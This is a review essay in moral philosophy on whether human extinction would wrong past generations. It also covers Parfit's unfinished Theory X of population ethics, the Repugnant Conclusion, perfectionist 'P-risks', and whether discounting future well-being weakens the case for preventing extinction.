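In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument relies on an unsupported assumption about existential benefits.

As part of the first objection, she disputes that a benefactor entrusts us with a duty to make the most of their sacrifice. She says trust requires a prior agreement, and we have made none with our ancestors. If I give my neighbours a million dollars hoping they will pay for their children's education, they do not betray my trust by remodelling their kitchen. She also looks for the point at which a sacrifice becomes worthwhile and finds problems with the various candidates.

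In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray my trust but may be justified in doing so, perhaps because they desperately need to change how they live. They use "trust" to mean the expectation that other people will respond to moral reasons, including the reasons that a sacrifice creates. It does not depend on an agreement or on what I happened to wish for. They accept that "trust" might be the wrong word.

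They also deny that there is a cut-off. Sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile, and making one more worthwhile is always better. Whether we have an obligation to do so depends on how much more worthwhile we would make the sacrifice, what we would have to give up, and how well the obligation fits with what we would be disposed to do anyway. This answers the demand for a cut-off but makes it hard to say when we have done enough for the dead, since another generation could always make their sacrifices a little more worthwhile.

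Finneron-Burns's criticism led them to think that their account might be too narrow. As stated, it does not apply if Michael gives up ten years to give Jeff at most five, yet Jeff still seems to wrong Michael by wasting those five. They suggest replacing "a greater good" with "some good", but warn that this may create other complications.

The second objection is more serious. In the transplant case, Jeff benefits. Finneron-Burns asks who benefits when we prevent extinction. If humanity does, she takes the benefit to be its longer lifespan. One person living for two billion years would then do more for humanity than six billion people living together over the next five thousand years, which is absurd. If future people benefit, Kaczmarek and Beard must assume that existing is good for them.

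They reply that a benefit to humanity need not depend on how long humanity lasts. They cite Frick's example of a world in which each generation vanishes without trace before the next begins. The species would survive, but it would lose its history, its traditions and the relationships between parents and children.

Kaczmarek and Beard prefer the other answer, though, and admit that they assume creating people with good lives is good for those people. They say this does not beg the question, because one can accept it and still deny that anyone has a claim to be created. In their argument, only the dead have a complaint. They add that most people already think a miserable existence can harm the person who has it. They point to our gratitude to people such as Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who helped to avert nuclear war by disobeying orders during the Cold War. Many of us would never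 have been born after such a war, so these men did not make us better off than we would otherwise have been. Kaczmarek and Beard think we are grateful because what the men did was still good for us.

### Whether the second argument stands alone

Kaczmarek and Beard are right that the second argument does not depend on the first one's conclusion, because the dead can have a complaint even if the unborn have none. But the second argument does assume that there is something good about the human future that the sacrifices of the dead made possible.

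Suppose a woman died in a war to free her country, hoping to benefit everyone who came after her. If humanity ended by agreement next year, several generations would already have benefited from her death, so her complaint would have to be about the further good that later generations would have brought. If existing would not be good for those later people, and humanity has no value of its own, it is hard to see what further good she has lost. Someone could say that she only wanted whoever came after her to live in freedom, and that extinction would not frustrate this wish because it would leave nobody living without freedom.

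So the argument does not strictly depend on existential benefits, because Frick's final value could take their place. A contractualist who rejects impersonal value as a ground for complaint might still accept its use here, since the complaint would belong to the woman and the value would only help explain what her sacrifice was for. But a philosopher can reject both arguments by holding that adding happy people is neutral, that existence cannot benefit anyone and that humanity is not valuable for its own sake.

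### Other kinds of unfinished business

Knutzen (2023) uses the same phrase for a different idea in *Unfinished Business*. Knutzen thinks extinction would be bad partly because it would leave humanity's great projects incomplete. Science, the main example, aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so people can make progress towards completing it, but art does not seem to have such an end point. Knutzen calls the value of advancing a worthwhile project towards its goal progress-value, and distinguishes it from perpetuation-value, the value of continuing something good.

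To separate this from well-being, Knutzen imagines that future scientific discoveries leave people no better off. Finding a unified theory of physics or learning whether intelligent life is common in the universe would still seem meaningful. Past scientists can share in such achievements, as every member of a relay team wins the race. But Knutzen thinks that it would be narcissistic to care mainly about one's own contribution, and that the achievement matters even to people who played no part in it.

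Knutzen is sceptical about duties to make past people's sacrifices worthwhile and sets them aside. Knutzen's proposal therefore doesn't require that extinction has a victim or that existence can benefit people, although Knutzen finds the latter plausible. But it offers little to a contractualist who follows Scanlon in excluding impersonal value. It also gives humanity no reason to continue once it has finished its important projects. Knutzen accepts this because there may be other reasons to prevent extinction. Kaczmarek and Beard's account has no such end point, because each new generation can add to what earlier sacrifices achieved.

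Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, finds Finneron-Burns's critique convincing and raises a further problem for anyone who values something in addition to the welfare of future people. Fanciullo imagines a future in which every life is just barely not worth living, then improves the lives one at a time until all are just barely worth living. At some point in between, 501 lives in every thousand might be slightly bad and 499 slightly good. If only welfare matters, extinction would be slightly better than this. Fanciullo thinks someone who also values honouring past sacrifices must either accept that this value could make such a future preferable to extinction, even though it contains more bad than good, or restrict the value arbitrarily.

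Kaczmarek and Beard can deal with the ends of this series, because they hold that past sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future people exist and have lives worth living. The mixed futures are harder for them, but their account is about whom we would wrong, while Fanciullo asks which outcome is better. They could agree that extinction is slightly better than the mixed future and still say that choosing extinction would wrong the dead, though they would then have to decide how to weigh the complaint of the dead against the suffering needed to satisfy it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's University of Western Ontario profile lists a current project on whether we have an obligation to our ancestors to preserve the species.

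## How much the long-term future counts, and what in it matters most

Someone can doubt that extinction would wrong anyone and still think it would be terrible, because so many good lives would never happen. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think killing the first 99% would be the greater loss, but Parfit thought killing the last 1% would be a far greater one, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

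In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that if each of the roughly ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He nevertheless concluded that developing technology safely matters far more than developing it quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-percentage-point improvement in our chance of settling them would justify a delay of over ten million years. The calculation changes if only people already alive count. Unless those people could expect to live to see the stars settled, sudden extinction would deprive each of them of about forty years of life, a loss Bostrom compared to disasters such as world poverty and disease.

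### Parfit's unfinished theory

In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that on Parfit's theory of population, extinction would also be a catastrophe, but what future lives contain would matter even more than how many there are. Parfit never finished this theory, which had to solve the Non-Identity Problem and the Mere Addition Paradox while avoiding both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Absurd Conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek think three principles from his last papers can do all this. They are interpreting Parfit, based partly on unpublished drafts, but they clearly find the theory attractive.

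The Simple View avoids the Absurd Conclusion because it holds that good lives never lose value as their number grows. The Absurd Conclusion follows if extra good lives count for less and less when many people live at the same time, while bad lives always count in full. Parfit imagined an enormous population in which one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. On these assumptions, the outcome would be very bad if all these people lived in a single century, but very good if the same number of people, with the same quality of life, lived over ten billion centuries.

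The Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle says that an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. A billion people at level 100 each receive more than two billion people at level 75, but the two billion receive more in total (150 billion units against 100 billion). Parfit gave no rule for weighing the two, and suggested in a draft that no precise rule may exist. The principle counts existential benefits (from being caused to exist) as well as comparative ones (from being made better off than one would otherwise have been). In Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Beard calls this solution to the Non-Identity Problem brilliant but says that the vast majority of people think it makes no sense.

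Parfit admitted that someone could accept this principle and still reach the Repugnant Conclusion. His answer was the Imprecise Lexical View, which keeps his claim that enough excellent lives are better than any number of poor ones, and adds that we can often compare very different goods only roughly. For example, Einstein may have been neither a greater nor a lesser genius than Bach, and still not exactly his equal, since a slightly greater Bach might still not have been greater than Einstein. When comparisons are rough in this way, the last population in a series can be worse than the first even if each is no worse than the one before it.

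Parfit applied the view to a hard version of the Mere Addition Paradox:

| World | Who exists | Total welfare | Level of the best lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N people at level 100 | 100 × N | 100 |
| Raised A Plus | N people at level 101 and a million times as many at 95 | About 95 million × N | 101 |
| B | As many people as in Raised A Plus, all at 99 | About 99 million × N | 99 |

Raised A Plus seems better than A, because the original group gains and everyone else has a life nearly as good. B seems better than Raised A Plus, because it has more welfare and shares it equally. If both claims are true, B is better than A, and repeating the steps leads down to lives barely worth living. Parfit rejected the second claim. He argued that, despite these advantages, B and Raised A Plus are only imprecisely equally good, because the best things in life are slightly worse in B. He admitted that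 it is hard to believe a fall from 101 to 99 could matter this much, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

### Whether imprecision solves the problem

Broome (2025) argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that Parfit did not need imprecision. He discusses a simpler argument, which assumes only that for any population with good lives, some larger population with slightly worse lives would be better. Repeating this step need not bring welfare down to level 1. Welfare could fall from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, halving its distance from 50 each time but never reaching 50. Every step could then be an improvement, and every comparison precise, without any population at level 1 being better than the first.

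The argument needs a finite series of improvements that ends with lives barely worth living to reach the Repugnant Conclusion. Broome points out that accepting such a series is equivalent to accepting the conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion should reject the series. But the version with Raised A Plus is harder to dismiss, because it lowers welfare by a whole point at each step and supports each reduction with two comparisons that look like improvements. Someone who follows Broome must still say that one of those comparisons eventually fails. But it could fail at a sharp cut-off, so avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not by itself a reason to believe in imprecision.

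Others doubt that imprecision is enough. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that imprecision arises only where lives differ in quality, and that a life can also be barely worth living because it is very short. If people each lived for one ecstatic minute, with all the memories of someone in A, their lives would differ from those in A only in length, which we can compare exactly, so enough of them would be better than A. If each person also had a hundred drab years, with the minute of ecstasy spread across them, this would seem better still, since nobody would have lost anything. So the view implies that a vast number of drab lives, with one minute of ecstasy in each, would be better than many of the best human lives.

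Beard and Kaczmarek could resist the first step of Fanciullo's argument. The things Parfit counts as best include friendship, achievement and bringing up children well, and nobody can do much of that in a minute, even if they seem to remember doing it. The argument works better against a view on which only the quality of experiences matters.

Fanciullo also points out that if enough excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, the value of drab lives has an upper limit, contrary to the Simple View. Beard and Kaczmarek quote a draft in which Parfit replied that not all reasons fit on one scale. Someone judging a competition has a reason to want a friend to win but also a reason, as judge, to ignore the friendship, however strong it is. The example shows that one reason can defeat another without outweighing it, but it doesn't explain why art or deep love should have this kind of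 priority over ordinary welfare.

### Losing the best things in life

Parfit also told a version of the paradox about the long-term future. A flourishing civilisation learns that the surface of the Earth will become uninhabitable, and digs caves in which its descendants will have lives barely worth living. It could then make a small sacrifice to stock the caves, and the people making it would lose much less than an equal number of later people would gain. If it keeps making such sacrifices, everyone in history, over millions of years, ends up with a life barely worth living. Beard and Kaczmarek say that under Theory X it is better to dig the caves, but the later sacrifices are not improvements, because they erode the best things in life.

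They then change Parfit's nuclear war example so that the survivors never recover and humanity lasts for millions of years with lives barely worth living. If no amount of ordinary welfare can make up for the best things in life, the war that destroys those things is a greater loss than the eventual extinction, however many lives that extinction prevents. If the survivors could recover, Parfit's original ranking would stand, because extinction would prevent all future art, science and love.

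Beard and Kaczmarek call the loss of the value that the best things in life add beyond welfare a "P-catastrophe" (P for "perfectionist"), and the risk of such a loss a "P-risk". They think we care far too little about these risks. But the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily be a P-catastrophe on the scale they imagine. They describe the survivors as living in tight-knit tribes, where people could presumably still love each other and bring up children well, both of which Parfit counted among the best things in life.

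This view has awkward implications for real decisions about extinction, which involve probabilities. If the best things outrank all ordinary welfare, even a tiny risk of losing them seems to outweigh any certain gain in welfare. Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach avoid this conclusion by limiting the total value of lesser goods. Suppose all ordinary welfare is worth at most 10 and one of the best things is worth 20. A 25% risk of losing it is an expected loss of 5, so enough welfare could justify taking the risk. But taking three such risks gives a 58% chance of losing it, an expected loss of 11.6, which no amount of welfare could justify.

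The Simple View rules out such a limit. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest instead that as the chance of keeping the best things falls, the gamble becomes easier to compare with a guaranteed gain in ordinary welfare. They say this idea needs more work, and it does not yet establish how much welfare to give up to reduce a P-risk.

They also think that Theory X may need to give suffering special importance. Parfit suggested that the ancient Greeks ought to have abolished slavery even if this had prevented most of their achievements, and that history would then have been imprecisely as good as it was. This makes sense if the badness of slavery is comparable to the loss of great art and philosophy. Beard's combined view gives suffering such importance, and the chapter cites it as a more sophisticated account of quality of life. But on Beard's view, a life that is good for the person living it can make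 the world worse if it contains enough suffering. Beard can therefore reject the Simple View, which Theory X keeps. Beard's view and Theory X are compatible only if "worth living" refers to quality of life in Parfit's broad sense, not to welfare level.

### Caring less about later well-being

Theory X counts future lives equally. Yet Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, defend caring less about well-being the later it comes. Economists discount future consumption using a formula that goes back to the work of Frank Ramsey in 1928:

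r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate and g is the rate of economic growth. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being itself is discounted. If growth is 2%, η is 1 and δ is 0.1%, then r is 2.1%, nearly all of it because future people will be richer. Ramsey called a positive δ "ethically indefensible". The economist Nicholas Stern used a δ of 0.1%, but only to allow for the yearly chance that humanity dies out.

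Beard and Kaczmarek agree that it would be absurd to think present well-being more valuable in itself. They compare time preference to the special concern of parents, who can care more about their own child without thinking that the child's welfare is worth more than a stranger's. They discuss four grounds for caring less about later well-being:

- **Equality:** Future people will probably be better off than we are. Parfit objected that some of them will still be poor, and Beard and Kaczmarek reply that their richer contemporaries should help them first.
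- **Special duties:** We owe more to people we have close relationships with, and the next generation are collectively our children.
- **Contingency:** Humanity may die out before a benefit arrives, and our choices affect which future people exist. Many of us think it matters more to give an existing person fifty more happy years than to create someone new who would live for fifty.
- **Causation:** We can help later people, but they cannot help us.

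Beard and Kaczmarek build their general argument on the last point. They imagine injured miners trapped in two shafts, with a tunnel that people can pass through only from shaft A to shaft B. People in A stand for the present and people in B for the future. To add some numbers, suppose each shaft has ten injured miners and ten people who can help. If the helpers in A divide equally between the shafts, the miners in A get five helpers and those in B get fifteen. If the helpers in A stay where they are, each group gets ten. So ensuring that everyone receives equal care can require people in A to care more about those nearby.

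The argument depends on the helpers in B doing their share. Beard and Kaczmarek leave for later work the question of what we should do if we become confident that future people will not help each other.

Beard and Kaczmarek also worry about how much we could be asked to give up. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that without time preference, if a sacrifice now brings even a tiny benefit to every later generation forever, the present generation should always sacrifice more, short of its entire income. Beard and Kaczmarek propose using the long-term interest rate to test which sacrifices are fair. At 3% a year, a sacrifice of 100 units now would have to bring benefits of more than about 1,900 units in a century. But interest rates reflect what people want for themselves, so it is not obvious why they should determine what one generation owes another.

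### What discounting does to the case against extinction

Beard and Kaczmarek claim that preventing extinction remains urgent under time preference, but that any duty to maximise future well-being becomes much weaker. They say the reduction in our duty to prevent extinction would be "relatively small and unimportant".

A simple model makes this doubtful. If well-being stays constant for T years and is discounted at an annual rate δ, its total value is (1 − e^(−δT)) ÷ δ years of present well-being. A billion years then count as about 1,000 at δ = 0.1%, and about 100 at 1%. Reducing the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth ten years of the whole world's present well-being at the lower rate, or one year at the higher rate. Either would still justify large sacrifices, but without discounting the same reduction is worth ten million years. A one-in-a-million reduction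 is worth 1,000 years without discounting, about nine hours at 0.1%, and less than an hour at 1%.

Whether discounting favours preventing extinction over improving the future depends on when each would take effect. A policy that raised well-being by 1% in every year from now on would be worth a hundredth as much as preventing immediate extinction, whatever the discount rate. If the improvement began in 1,000 years, it would be worth about 3.7 years of present well-being at a discount rate of 0.1%, and about 24 minutes at 1%. But discounting reduces the value of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen in 1,000 years by the same proportion.

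Discounting can also strengthen the case for speed. Beard and Kaczmarek present Bostrom's argument as a call to reach technological maturity as quickly as possible, although he concluded that safety should come first. Bostrom was willing to allow some discounting, but even a low rate greatly reduces the delay that extra safety would justify. If we are almost certain to build a vast and lasting civilisation, raising our chance by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten years at an annual discount rate of 0.1%, or one year at 1%, instead of the ten million years that Bostrom gave.

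The mineshaft argument gives better support for putting the prevention of extinction first. Later generations can do a lot to improve their own lives, so we can fairly leave some of that work to them, but they cannot prevent an extinction that happens before they are born.

### Duties and outcomes

Time preference is compatible with Theory X if Theory X ranks outcomes and δ affects only what we owe to people. Parfit thought it defensible that we should give some benefits to people alive now instead of greater benefits to future people, even when this makes the outcome worse. In their chapter on Theory X, Beard and Kaczmarek also count it as an advantage that Parfit's wide principles need not give future people equal weight in our moral consideration. On this reading, a happy life in a thousand years is worth as much as one today, but we have a weaker duty to bring it about. The 1,000 years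 in the calculation would then measure the strength of our duties, and the billion years would keep their full value.

It is hard to treat all four grounds for discounting as matters of duty. The chance that humanity dies out affects likely outcomes, because it reduces the well-being we can expect from a policy. Parfit wanted to count that chance directly rather than discount for time, but Beard and Kaczmarek think this disagreement is mostly about terminology. If δ is only Stern's 0.1%, then 1,000 years is just humanity's expected lifespan. Beard and Kaczmarek also say that the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle supports conclusions like theirs about unfair burdens, although that principle ranks outcomes. They would need to separate these parts of δ to show that their discounting leaves Theory X's equal counting intact.

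### Existential hope

In *Existential Hope* (2025), Beard writes for a wider audience about how people can face threats to humanity's survival together. CSER describes existential hope as the possibility that humanity is the first species able to foresee its own destruction and shape its future to avoid it. In *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, a Foresight Institute podcast about the book's themes, Beard discusses the dangers of trying to reach a perfect end state, and why it may be safer for each generation to make its own improvements. The episode also raises the possibility that we can make the future go well without an abstract philosophical theory, which is very different from searching for Theory X.

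The distrust of utopia fits the earlier paper's warning about a "headlong rush towards technological maturity", but it does not depend on discounting future well-being. Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, learns from the book that the end of "humanity" matters more than the end of the human species. This resembles the idea of P-risks, since on both views survival is not enough. But the wording is Cherry's, and he is concerned with forces that already oppress and dehumanise the most vulnerable people.
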